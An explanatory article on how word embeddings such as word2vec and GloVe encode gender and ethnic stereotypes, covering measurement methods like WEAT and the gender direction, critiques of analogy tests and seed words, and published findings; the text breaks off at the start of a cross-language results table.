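# Gender and ethnic stereotypes in word embeddings, and the methods for reducing them

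## What is a word embedding, and what counts as a stereotype in one?

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector, or list of numbers. A program learns each word's vector from the words that occur around it in a large body of text, called the corpus. Words with related meanings end up with similar vectors, so search engines, translation systems and other language software can use the vectors as rough representations of meaning. The vectors also reflect what the people who wrote the corpus implied about women, men and ethnic groups. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found strong gender stereotypes even in vectors trained on Google News articles by professional journalists.

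### How a word becomes a vector

In the 1950s the linguists Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth noticed that synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" tend to appear near the same words. The distributional hypothesis is the general claim that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with "ongchoi", a leafy green also called water spinach. A reader who doesn't know the word but sees it near "garlic", "rice" and "salty sauces", and has seen "spinach" and "chard" near the same words, will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

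A program can get to the same guess by counting. It takes each occurrence of a word, looks at perhaps four words on either side, and tallies what it finds. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia:

| | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is already a vector. A full row would have a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 of them, and nearly all the entries would be zero. Word2vec and GloVe, the two methods behind most of the embeddings that researchers have examined for stereotypes, compress the same kind of information into roughly 50 to 1,000 numbers per word. The individual numbers no longer have a clear interpretation, so there is no column for "pie" or for "female".

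Google's word2vec comes from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013), which proposed training a program either to predict a word from its neighbours (the continuous bag-of-words model) or to predict the neighbours from the word (skip-gram). The purpose of both tasks is to produce the word vectors, which the program adjusts to make its predictions.

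In the most common form of skip-gram, every word starts with random vectors, one for its role as the target and one for its role as a neighbour. The program reads "a tablespoon of apricot jam" and takes "apricot" and "jam" as a true pair. It then draws a few words at random, say "aardvark" and "seven", to make false pairs. For each pair it computes the probability that the second word, with vector c, really is a neighbour of the first, with vector w:

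P(neighbour) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w))

Here c·w is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The program then shifts the vectors slightly to raise the probability for "jam" and lower it for "aardvark", and moves on to the next pair. Over a whole corpus, these shifts push words that appear among the same sorts of words in the same directions. "Wrote" and "said" therefore end up with similar vectors, whether or not they often appear next to each other.

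GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning introduced at Stanford in 2014, first counts how often words occur near each other across the entire corpus. It then fits vectors to the logarithms of those counts, giving some counts more weight than others. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg later showed that skip-gram also implicitly compresses a reweighted table of co-occurrence counts. Both methods can therefore pick up regularities in which people or things are mentioned together in the corpus.

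Word embeddings depend partly on choices unrelated to the corpus, such as how many words around each word count as its context. In one experiment, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools when this window was two words on each side, but Harry Potter characters and terms such as "Dumbledore" and "half-blood" when it was five. Word2vec can also produce different vectors on two runs over the same text because it starts from random numbers. To study associations in a particular corpus, Jurafsky and Martin recommend training several embeddings on resampled documents and averaging the results.

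### Cosine similarity and analogy arithmetic

The usual measure of how closely two words are associated is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v·w) / (|v| |w|)

The bars stand for the length of a vector. Dividing by the lengths matters because frequent words have longer count vectors, and a raw dot product would make them look similar to everything. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Using the counts in the table, the cosine is 0.996 for "information" and "digital" and 0.018 for "information" and "cherry". When researchers write that one word lies "near" another in an embedding, they generally mean the cosine is high.

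Differences between vectors also carry information. The difference between "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between "man" and "woman", so if you subtract "man" from "king" and add "woman", the nearest word other than those three is "queen". Mikolov and colleagues built a test of 8,869 questions about meaning (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?) and 10,675 about grammar, and counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected word exactly. In a comparison of models trained on the same 320 million words, skip-gram got 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions right. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) reported about 72% over the whole set, both for GloVe's 2014 vectors and for vectors they trained on newer text.

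These scores slightly overstate how well the arithmetic works. The program excludes the words in the question from its possible answers because the nearest vector is usually one of them. Without that rule, it returns "potato" or "potatoes" when asked what is to "potato" as "red" is to "cherry". The method also does well on capitals and word endings but much less well on many other relations. The "queen" result is decent evidence that the step from "man" to "woman" captures something about gender. A single striking answer is weaker evidence, such as the "homemaker" in Bolukbasi and colleagues' title, which came from the same kind of arithmetic.

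### Static and contextual embeddings

Word2vec and GloVe are static embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. "Mouse" gets a single list of numbers for both the rodent and the computer device, a sort of average over its uses. A contextual embedding computes a new vector for each occurrence, so "mouse" gets different vectors in a sentence about rodents and a sentence about computers. ELMo (2018) was the first major system of this type, and Google's BERT followed soon after.

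Most language software now uses contextual embeddings. In *Tracing the Evolution of Word Embedding Techniques in Natural Language Processing*, Nguyen, Sai and Nguyen (2026) surveyed 149 papers that introduced or improved embedding methods. They found that the odds of a paper being about contextual or sentence-level methods were 6.4 times higher after the release of GPT-3 in 2020 than before. A large language model still begins by looking up a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word in a static table, and its later layers mix in the context.

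In 2026, static embeddings are still used as separate tools mostly where it helps that they need little computing power or are easy to inspect. *Do Static Embeddings Add Value to Hybrid Dutch Retrieval?* (2026) tested them as one component of a Dutch search system, and the procedure that chose the best mix of components never gave them any weight. The experiment measured only the quality of the results, so they might still be useful where speed, memory or energy is tight. In research on how words change meaning, static vectors were the norm until about 2021 or 2022. Contextual vectors have since become the everyday tool, according to *DHPLT* (2026), a multilingual collection of texts and embeddings for that research, but it also includes static vectors because many people still use them. Having one vector per word per period makes comparison across time easy, as *Computational conceptual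 history of scientific concepts* (2026) notes, but it blurs the different senses of a word together.

Social scientists have another reason to keep static embeddings. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, argues that a representation can be excellent for prediction but poor for measurement. Contextual vectors mix meaning with syntax, punctuation, capitalization and word frequency, and they differ from layer to layer, so a researcher has to justify which layer to measure. With static embeddings, a researcher can draw a line between two groups of words, see where a third word falls along it, and look up that word's neighbours. Most research on stereotypes in embeddings relies on this kind of measurement.

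### What stands for a gender or an ethnic group

Sex, gender and grammatical gender are distinct. Sex refers to bodily characteristics such as chromosomes and reproductive anatomy. Gender is social, and covers people's identities as women, men or neither, and the roles and expectations that a society attaches to them. Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that other words must agree with. French "table" is feminine and German "Mädchen" (girl) is neuter, but neither classification describes anyone's sex or gender.

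An embedding is built from words alone, so researchers can use it to measure gender only as people write about it. Social gender, biological sex and grammatical gender can still overlap in the data. Bolukbasi and colleagues count "beard" and "uterus" as arguably gender-specific, though both words are about bodies. In a language with grammatical gender, a noun's vector also reflects the articles and adjectives around it, which can move "table" closer to the female words for purely grammatical reasons. Grammar sometimes marks a person's gender too. Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) note in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* that "I am happy" is "je suis heureux" when a man says it and "je suis heureuse" when a woman does.

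To find gender in a static table, researchers hand-pick seed words to represent each group. Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John. They used several because any one pair is unreliable. "Man", for example, is also an exclamation, a verb, and an old word for everybody. They checked the pairs against lists of words that American crowd workers had called female or male, either by definition or by stereotype. Using "woman" and "man", they sorted 90% of the definitional words and 83% of the stereotyped ones correctly. Using "Mary" and "John", they sorted 75% of the definitional words and 87% of the stereotyped ones correctly. First names seem to work better for sorting words by stereotype than by definition.

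Ethnicity has no such pairs. "Black" and "white" are primarily colour words, and their vectors reflect that, so researchers use names instead. Aylin Caliskan and colleagues used names like "Leroy" and "Shaniqua" to represent African Americans and "Brad" and "Courtney" to represent European Americans, while Nikhil Garg and colleagues used surnames, such as Chinese ones. This works reasonably well, but a name can also suggest its bearer's age, class and (if it is a first name) gender, and the vector does not separate these from ethnicity.

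Most studies treat gender as binary. Bolukbasi and colleagues limit themselves to female–male bias, and Sun and colleagues define gender bias as prejudice "toward one gender over the other". One exception, described in Sun and colleagues' review, is a set of test sentences about occupations that includes gender-neutral pronouns; the set they compare it with uses only "he" and "she". A line from "he" to "she" cannot represent a person who is neither, because its midpoint counts as neutral. Older vectors also lacked some of the relevant vocabulary. Carlson and colleagues list "nonbinary" among the words that are new in their vectors from Wikipedia and newswire text, compared with the 2014 version.

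### When an association is a stereotype

Research on gender stereotypes in word embeddings depends on separating two kinds of words. Gender-definition words, such as "mother", "brother", "waiter" and "businesswoman", refer to one gender by their meaning. Gender-neutral words, such as "nurse", "programmer" and "shoes", don't specify a gender, even if they are associated with one.

In a word embedding, "mother" lies nearer to "woman" than to "man", as it should, because a mother is a female parent. "Nurse" is fairly close to both words, since nurses are people, but it lies nearer to "woman". Bolukbasi and colleagues object to that difference. Nothing in the meaning of "nurse" favours one gender, so on their account its distances to "woman" and "man" should be equal, and the gap between them is a bias.

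Bolukbasi and colleagues define stereotypes as biases that are widely held among a group of people, so identifying one depends partly on what people believe. They asked crowd workers in the United States to judge which associations were stereotypes, because such beliefs vary between cultures. Even a stereotype that looks like a compliment, such as associating "attractive" with women, can do damage if it comes at the expense of words like "professional", they point out.

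Under this definition, the association between "nurse" and women counts as a stereotype even though most nurses are women and the vector may be accurate, because the test is what the word means, not who does the job. Defining stereotypes this way is a choice that suits some purposes better than others. A historian of work would want to keep the association in order to study it, while someone building a tool to rank CVs would want to remove it. Bolukbasi and colleagues allow for this when they speak of words that should be neutral "for the application in question".

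### Two kinds of harm

In 2017, the researcher Kate Crawford distinguished representational harms, in which a system demeans or misdescribes a group, from other kinds of harm, and much of the later work has adopted this distinction. Sun and colleagues give the example of a program that translated "He is a nurse. She is a doctor." into Hungarian and back. Hungarian has one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so the program had to supply the English pronouns, and it made the nurse female and the doctor male.

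An allocative harm occurs when a system denies a group resources such as jobs or credit. Jurafsky and Martin give the hypothetical example of a recruiter who searches for programmers with software that relies on an embedding. If men's names are closer to "programmer" than women's names are, the software would rank John's CV above Mary's even if the two CVs differed only in the name, and Mary might not get an interview.

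Allocation bias and representational bias can be hard to separate. Sun and colleagues connect allocation bias with systems that perform better on data from the majority gender, but they list speech recognition that works better for male voices as an example of representational bias. A woman whose dictation software keeps failing has arguably experienced both kinds of bias.

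## How is a stereotype in an embedding measured?

The simplest measurement is the difference between a word's cosine similarity with "she" and its cosine similarity with "he". A single pair of seed words is unreliable, so the standard measures pool many seed words. These measures differ mainly in how they pool the words and what they compare.

### The gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the male vector from the female one in each of their ten seed pairs, which gave ten difference vectors. These vectors aren't parallel, as they would be if the words in each pair differed only in gender. Each pair also has its own associations, and word counts from any finite corpus are noisy.

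Principal component analysis finds the direction that the differences have most in common. Call the differences d₁ to d₁₀, each scaled to length 1. The gender direction g is the unit vector that makes this sum as large as possible:

(d₁·g)² + (d₂·g)² + … + (d₁₀·g)²

Each term is the share of one difference that lies along g, so the average of the ten terms is the share of all the variation that g explains. In the Google News vectors, g explained most of the variation, and the next-best direction explained far less. For ten random vectors, the share declines gradually from one direction to the next. The sharp drop in the Google News vectors is therefore good evidence that the ten pairs have something in common, and gender is the obvious candidate because the words in each pair differ mainly in gender.

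A word's cosine with g shows how far it leans towards the female or the male end. Zero is not a reliable boundary between the two, because even "male" lies slightly on the female side, though not as far as "female". Bolukbasi and colleagues guess that phrases like "male nurse" may be the reason.

Some researchers skip the principal component analysis. *Online images amplify gender bias*, a 2024 study in *Nature*, uses a method from Austin Kozlowski and colleagues that builds the gender dimension from a cluster of five female words ("woman", "her", "she", "female", "girl") and a matching male cluster.

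### Direct and indirect bias

DirectBias is the average lean of a list of words that ought to be neutral. With N for the list and |N| for the number of words in it,

DirectBias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c, summed over every word w in N

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 1, the measure is the average of the leans' absolute values. At c = 0, any lean counts as 1, which might suit a college admissions system where even a slight preference is unacceptable.

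For 327 occupation words in the Google News vectors, DirectBias with c = 1 was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this to confirm that many occupations have a substantial gender component. But the average is fairly modest, since two random directions in 300 dimensions have an absolute cosine of about 0.05 on average. It also doesn't show whether a few words lean heavily, and because the formula ignores signs, a list of words that all lean male can score the same as one where half lean male and half lean female.

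Indirect bias is an association between two neutral words that arises from gender. To measure it, Bolukbasi and colleagues split each word vector w into the part along the gender direction, w_g = (w·g)g, and the remainder, w⊥ = w − w_g. For vectors of length 1, the gender share of the similarity between w and v is

β(w, v) = [w·v − (w⊥·v⊥) / (|w⊥| |v⊥|)] / (w·v)

The first term in the square brackets is the cosine between the two words, and the second is their cosine after the gender component is removed from both vectors. Suppose two words have a cosine of 0.20 and each has a component of 0.3 along g. The gender components contribute 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the cosine, leaving 0.11. Rescaling the shortened vectors to length 1 gives 0.11 / 0.91 = 0.12. The cosine has fallen from 0.20 to 0.12, so β is about 40%.

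The test case was the line from "football" to "softball", two words with gender-neutral meanings. The five occupations nearest the softball end were "pitcher", "bookkeeper", "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". For "receptionist", β was 67%, meaning that about two-thirds of its similarity to "softball" disappears when the gender component is removed. For "pitcher" it was −1%, as one would hope, because pitcher is a position in softball. At the football end, β was 2% for "footballer" and 31% for "businessman".

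Two words can both lean male and still be similar for good reasons, like "mathematician" and "geometry", and β helps separate those reasons from gender. But β captures only the part of gender that lies along the direction g. It is also divided by the words' original cosine similarity, so it becomes erratic when that similarity is close to zero.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares lists of words instead of using a gender direction. It is arguably the most popular benchmark for bias in word embeddings, according to *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025). Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan introduced WEAT in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), and *Science* published a revised version of the paper in 2017.

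The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male names and female names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career words and family words. Each target word w gets an association score, its average cosine with the first attribute set minus its average cosine with the second:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size d is the gap between the two target sets, measured in standard deviations:

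d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose there are four target words: two male names that score 0.3 and 0.1, and two female names that score −0.1 and −0.3. The means are 0.2 and −0.2, so the gap is 0.4. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.224, gives a d of 1.79. Some software computes the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of words, which gives a d of 1.55. By convention, a d of 0.8 is a large effect, and the maximum is 2.

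The permutation test then checks how easily a random split of the same words could match this result. Its test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y. Four words split into two equal sets in six ways:

| Scores in X | Scores in Y | Test statistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3, 0.1 (the actual split) | −0.1, −0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.3, −0.1 | 0.1, −0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.3, −0.3 | 0.1, −0.1 | 0 |
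| 0.1, −0.1 | 0.3, −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.1, −0.3 | 0.3, −0.1 | −0.4 |
| −0.1, −0.3 | 0.3, 0.1 | −0.8 |

Only the actual split reaches 0.8, so the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17, which is nowhere near the usual threshold of 0.05. No set of scores could do better, because with four words one split in six is the rarest possible outcome. Three words per set allow 20 splits and a p-value of exactly 0.05 at best. The eight male and eight female names in the standard career–family test allow 12,870, so there a clean separation gives a p-value below 0.0001. (The formula in the 2016 draft has a strict "greater than" sign, which would make p zero in this example. The draft's own explanation includes ties, as the count here does.)

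Neither d nor p depends on the absolute size of the cosine gaps, so dividing all four scores by 100 would leave both unchanged. A large d therefore means that the two sets of names hardly overlap in their scores, which can happen even when every score is tiny. The test also only compares the two sets with each other. If both are nearer to career words than to family words, d shows only that this difference is larger for one set.

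### Where WEAT comes from, and what its model measures in people

WEAT is based on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. Participants sort words using two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share the other with unpleasant words. In another round, the pairing is reversed. People sort much faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words. The IAT uses this difference in speed to measure the strength of the association, while WEAT uses cosine similarity.

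Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took their word lists from the psychological studies they were replicating, dropping some rare names, so they had little room to choose words that would give a striking result. For flowers and insects, the IAT had an effect size of 1.35 with 32 participants, and WEAT gave 1.50. The larger number doesn't show that the embedding is more biased than the people, because the IAT's statistics describe variation between people and between trials, while WEAT's describe variation between words. An embedding has no individual participants and is something like an average over everyone who wrote the corpus.

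Psychologists disagree about what the IAT measures. Greenwald thinks it detects biases that people are unaware of or don't truthfully report, and Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019), in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?*, write that such biases can determine behaviour. Others think the test mostly picks up associations that are common in a culture, which a person can know without endorsing. This second view fits quite well with a 1998 finding that African Americans also showed a bias in favour of European Americans on the IAT, though a weaker one than European Americans did.

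Whether IAT scores predict what people do is also in dispute. When *Science* published the WEAT paper, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, the journal's summary stated that the IAT "has predictive value". The paper's 2016 draft cites a study by Lee in which IAT scores did not predict how participants cooperated in a laboratory.

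A WEAT score can still describe a corpus accurately if the IAT is a poor guide to private attitudes, but it can't show the attitudes of the people who wrote the text. The two tests do seem to measure related things. According to the review *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, Kurdi and colleagues measured how warm and how competent 20 social groups appeared in 600 billion words of online text. Groups that appeared warmer also tended to appear more competent, both in the embeddings and in people's IAT scores, although an influential theory in psychology holds that the two traits are unrelated or inversely related.

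Wang and colleagues instead object that WEAT blends what writers openly claim about a group with what they imply. They tried to separate the two by scoring the sentiment of sentences. Sentences that named a group counted as explicit bias, and sentences that mentioned a typical member, such as someone with a typical first name, counted as implicit bias. In English Wikipedia, the explicit score was more positive for African Americans, while the implicit score was more positive for European Americans. This suggests that a single WEAT score can hide opposite tendencies. But the labels are partly a matter of definition, since a sentence about a named person doesn't show that its writer was unaware of a bias.

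### Comparing groups and decades

A historian usually wants to know whether an association grew or shrank, which calls for a measure that is easy to repeat across many embeddings. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used the relative norm difference. They averaged the vectors of each group's seed words to get one vector per group, v₁ and v₂. Then they took each neutral word m, such as an occupation, and subtracted its distance to the second group from its distance to the first:

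relative norm difference = Σ (|m − v₁| − |m − v₂|), summed over the neutral words

A positive total means the neutral words lie nearer to the second group. If "nurse" were 1.10 from the average of the male words and 1.02 from the average of the female words, it would add 0.08 to the total.

Garg and colleagues applied this formula to separate embeddings for each decade of the twentieth century. Scores from different decades can be compared because the formula uses only distances within a single embedding, even though the coordinates of separately trained embeddings don't correspond. Using cosines instead of distances made almost no difference, with correlations between the two versions ranging from 0.973 to 0.999 in eight comparisons.

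For ethnic groups, they used 20 surnames each for White, Hispanic and Asian Americans. The same selection procedure produced almost identical lists for White and Black Americans, so they left Black Americans out. With three groups, they compared a word's distance to one group with its average distance to the other two. The same occupation can therefore rank near the top for more than one group, as "mason" did for both Hispanic and White Americans. They warn against reading much into any single word's rank and concentrate on large shifts across whole lists.

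### What is wrong with analogies?

Analogies are a poor way to measure bias in embeddings, although they supplied its best-known examples. The standard method for solving them, which adds and subtracts vectors, excludes the words in the question from its answers. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) noted in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that the method therefore cannot answer "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" with "doctor", which is arguably the unbiased answer.

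They changed the code to allow input words and reran some famous queries on the Google News vectors:

| Query | Input words barred | Input words allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

That undermines "homemaker" as evidence of bias, but the right-hand column doesn't show that the embedding is unbiased either. When Nissim and colleagues allowed input words on the standard set of factual analogies, accuracy fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because the method returned the second word of the question. For example, it completed "man is to king as woman is to" with "king". The answer "doctor" is no more proof that the embedding is unbiased than "king" is proof that it doesn't encode the meaning of "queen".

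Bolukbasi and colleagues also had a different procedure, which the criticism affects less. Instead of starting from "doctor", it starts only from "she" and "he" and searches the vocabulary for pairs of words x and y that differ in the same way:

score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The distance limit keeps the two words related in meaning. The search can't return "doctor–doctor" either, because the difference between a word and itself is zero. But the search is for pairs that differ by gender, so a repeated word wouldn't be a sensible answer, and there are plenty of harmless pairs like "queen–king" to fill the list. Ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs, and for 29 of those pairs, at least half the workers saw a stereotype. This is better evidence than a single hand-picked query, because nobody chose the occupations in advance.

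The answer still depends on the settings. Nissim and colleagues used this formula to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to" and got "midwife" with the original settings, "nurse" with a smaller vocabulary and "gynecologist" with a larger one. Bolukbasi and colleagues had kept only the 50,000 most frequent words, which excluded "gynecologist", ranked 51,839th. "Gynecologist" may not be a biased answer, since it could refer to a doctor who treats women. If the standard method can return input words, it completes "man is to doctor as dog is to" with "veterinarian".

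Researchers can also look for the answer they expect. In a 2019 paper, Thomas Manzini and colleagues reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", but they had accidentally reversed the query, and the actual result was "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They corrected the error in later versions. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the analogies in the last version, one of the reported words ranked, on average, 7,172nd in the list of answers.

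Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases. Their criticism doesn't apply to DirectBias, WEAT or the relative norm difference, because these measures compare a word's closeness to two groups without having to choose a single word as the answer.

### The choice of seed words

All of these measures depend on lists of words that someone chose, called seed sets. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers. Seven of the papers reused seeds from earlier work on bias, and six borrowed them from the social sciences. Some lists contained stereotypes themselves. One female list consisted of jobs such as "nanny" and "librarians", a list for domestic work included "mom", and a list for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled". WEAT's own list of unpleasant words includes "poverty", "jail" and "cancer". If a corpus often mentions a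 group in connection with poverty, the group will score as unpleasant even if every writer was sympathetic.

Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of word list matters, using the example of a scholar who asks whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained embeddings on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, and measured how close six published lists of female words were to unpleasant words. The romance results were consistent across the lists. The history and biography results varied so much that the scholar could have found a clear difference between the genres or none, depending on the list.

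How the seeds are paired also matters. With the original gender pairs, one direction dominated in a small embedding trained on *New York Times* articles, as it had in the Google News vectors. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairs, so that "mother" might go with "he", no single direction dominated. This is expected, because "mother" and "he" differ in more than gender. For social class pairs such as "richest" and "poorest", however, one direction explained more of the variation after shuffling than before. A dominant direction therefore does not prove that the seeds have captured the intended concept.

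Seeds for ethnicity can fail altogether. Antoniak and Mimno sorted the vocabulary along the direction between two seed sets and measured how far apart the sets ended up, on a scale from 0 to 1. A female and a male list scored 0.91. A list of Black surnames and a list of White surnames scored 0.05. Both surname lists included "Harris" and "Robinson", which helps explain the low score. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that WEAT also needs paired seeds that are about equally common, and proved that it tends to overestimate bias.

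### How reliable are the measures?

Psychologists judge a test by its reliability (how consistent its scores are) and its validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to). Reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it, as *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains. Researchers who measure bias in language technology have had no agreed standard for either. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) found that researchers defended their measures with a mixture of intuition, theory and experiment.

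WEAT compares words by cosine similarity, which is a good guide to meaning when vectors spread out fairly evenly in all directions. In many models, though, the vectors bunch together, so unrelated words look similar. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, corrected for this by "whitening" the vectors, which means subtracting the average vector, then shrinking the directions in which the vectors vary a lot and stretching those in which they vary little. They ran the ten standard WEAT tests on seven models before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 stopped being statistically significant and 10 became significant.

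Static embeddings did better than this total suggests. Four of their 20 results changed, all by losing significance. The association of male names with careers and female names with family fell only slightly, from 1.72 to 1.63 in GloVe and from 1.89 to 1.81 in word2vec. In the largest of the three tests on European American and African American names, the result fell from 0.95 to 0.24 in GloVe and lost significance in both embeddings, but the results of the two smaller tests remained significant.

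The case for believing the corrected numbers depends on whether whitening improves the vectors. It seems to improve the GloVe vectors, since the correlation between cosines and human judgements of similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.59 on a standard set of word pairs. For word2vec, the correlation fell slightly on that set and rose slightly on another, so there is less reason to prefer the corrected results. The career–family result looks solid in both embeddings. The racial result in GloVe depends on the method, at least in the fairly small version of GloVe that Ono and colleagues used.

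Even after whitening, a cosine may not measure the intended quality. Li, Yu and colleagues argue in *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) that researchers too often label a convenient cosine "bias" or "novelty" without checking what it measures. A vector mixes the quality of interest with topic, style and much else, and if those other parts are large, they dominate the cosine. Li and colleagues recommend testing each measure on cases where experts already agree on the answer, and checking that it tracks the intended quality rather than the other parts. They write mainly about whole documents, but the problem applies equally to the names used to represent ethnic groups.

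Some recent studies use these tests more carefully. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of embedding models for recruitment, adds estimates of variance where earlier work often gave a single number. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applies WEAT to 40 job postings in two current embedding models, but treats the scores only as indirect support for its chatbot experiments, because the chatbots are different models from the ones WEAT tested.

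## Which gender and ethnic stereotypes have been found?

Researchers have found mostly familiar gender stereotypes in word embeddings. Women's names are nearer to family words and men's names are nearer to career words in every language and embedding method compared below. In several embeddings, African American names are also nearer to unpleasant words than European American names are, but this result depends much more on the embedding.

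### Occupations in the Google News vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations along the line from "she" to "he", leaving out words like "businesswoman" that have a gender built in. These were the twelve most extreme words at each end:

| End of the line | Occupations, most extreme first |
| --- | --- |
| Female | homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite, hairdresser, nanny, bookkeeper, stylist, housekeeper, interior designer, guidance counselor |
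| Male | maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher, captain, architect, financier, warrior, broadcaster, magician, fighter pilot, boss |

Ten crowd workers in the United States then judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between their ratings and the words' positions on the line was 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order. The positions therefore match Americans' stereotypes fairly well overall, but are wrong for many individual occupations.

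The ranking of occupations was much the same in GloVe vectors trained on a crawl of the web, with a correlation of 0.81. Caliskan and colleagues compared the same two embeddings using a different measure and found a correlation of 0.86. Occupations therefore seem to have similar gender associations in professional journalism and on the general web.

The search for pairs of words that differ in the way "she" and "he" do found both stereotyped and appropriate pairs. Of the 150 pairs, crowd workers judged 29 stereotyped, including "sewing–carpentry", "nurse–surgeon" and "cupcakes–pizzas". At least half the workers rated 72 of the pairs as appropriate, such as "queen–king" and "convent–monastery".

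### Ten tests from psychology

Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, then repeated the tests on word2vec's Google News vectors. A positive effect size means the first group of target words is more strongly associated than the second with the first group of attribute words.

| Targets | Attributes | GloVe | word2vec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers / insects | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.54 |
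| Musical instruments / weapons | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American / African American names from an IAT study | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| European American / African American names from a CV experiment | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| The same names from the CV experiment | pleasant / unpleasant (shorter lists) | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male / female names | career / family | 1.81 | 1.89 |
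| Mathematics / arts | male / female words | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts | male / female words | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental / physical illness | temporary / permanent | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young / old people's names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.21 | −0.08 |

Every result was statistically significant except the last one in word2vec. Flowers and insects are a control, since hardly anyone objects to a preference for flowers. If WEAT had missed an association that nearly everyone shares, there would be little reason to trust it on race or gender. But passing the control doesn't show that the other scores measure prejudice.

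The gender effects were large in both embeddings. The career–family test used names such as "John" and "Amy", with career words like "salary" and family words like "wedding". The mathematics and science tests used words such as "brother" and "she" instead of names, so the gender findings don't depend only on names.

The racial results varied more between embeddings. The original IAT study had 50 names per group, but many of the African American names were too rare in the web text to use. Caliskan and colleagues dropped those names and an equal number of European American ones, leaving 32 per group. The effect size was 1.41 in GloVe and 0.58 in word2vec, whose training corpus was about a tenth of the size and contained the rarer names less often.

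The other two racial tests used names from an experiment on hiring. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 CVs that were identical apart from the candidates' names. Candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. Bertrand and Mullainathan later argued that implicit bias helps explain the gap. Caliskan and colleagues present their result as further evidence for this, because the group of names that got fewer interviews is also nearer to unpleasant words. The evidence is indirect, because WEAT compares the two sets of names as groups and can't show that the individual names with the worst associations got the fewest interviews. The embedding also contains no information about what those employers thought.

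These two tests help answer the objection that WEAT's unpleasant words include "jail" and "poverty". The shorter list of unpleasant words contains eight words, including "agony", "nasty" and "failure", and none of them concerns crime or poverty. With the shorter lists, the effect size fell from 1.50 to 1.28 in GloVe and from 1.24 to 0.72 in word2vec. Words about social conditions may account for some of the association, but much of it remains without them.

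### Other languages and other methods

Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, translated the WEAT word lists into six languages by machine and had native speakers correct the translations. Where a translation specified a person's gender, as with German "Freund" and "Freundin" (friend), they included both forms. They then tested vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia with fastText, a relative of word2vec that also uses fragments of words. The table shows four of the six tests they could run in all seven languages, and an asterisk marks a result that wasn't statistically significant.

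| Test | English | German | Spanish | Italian | Croatian | Russian | Turkish |
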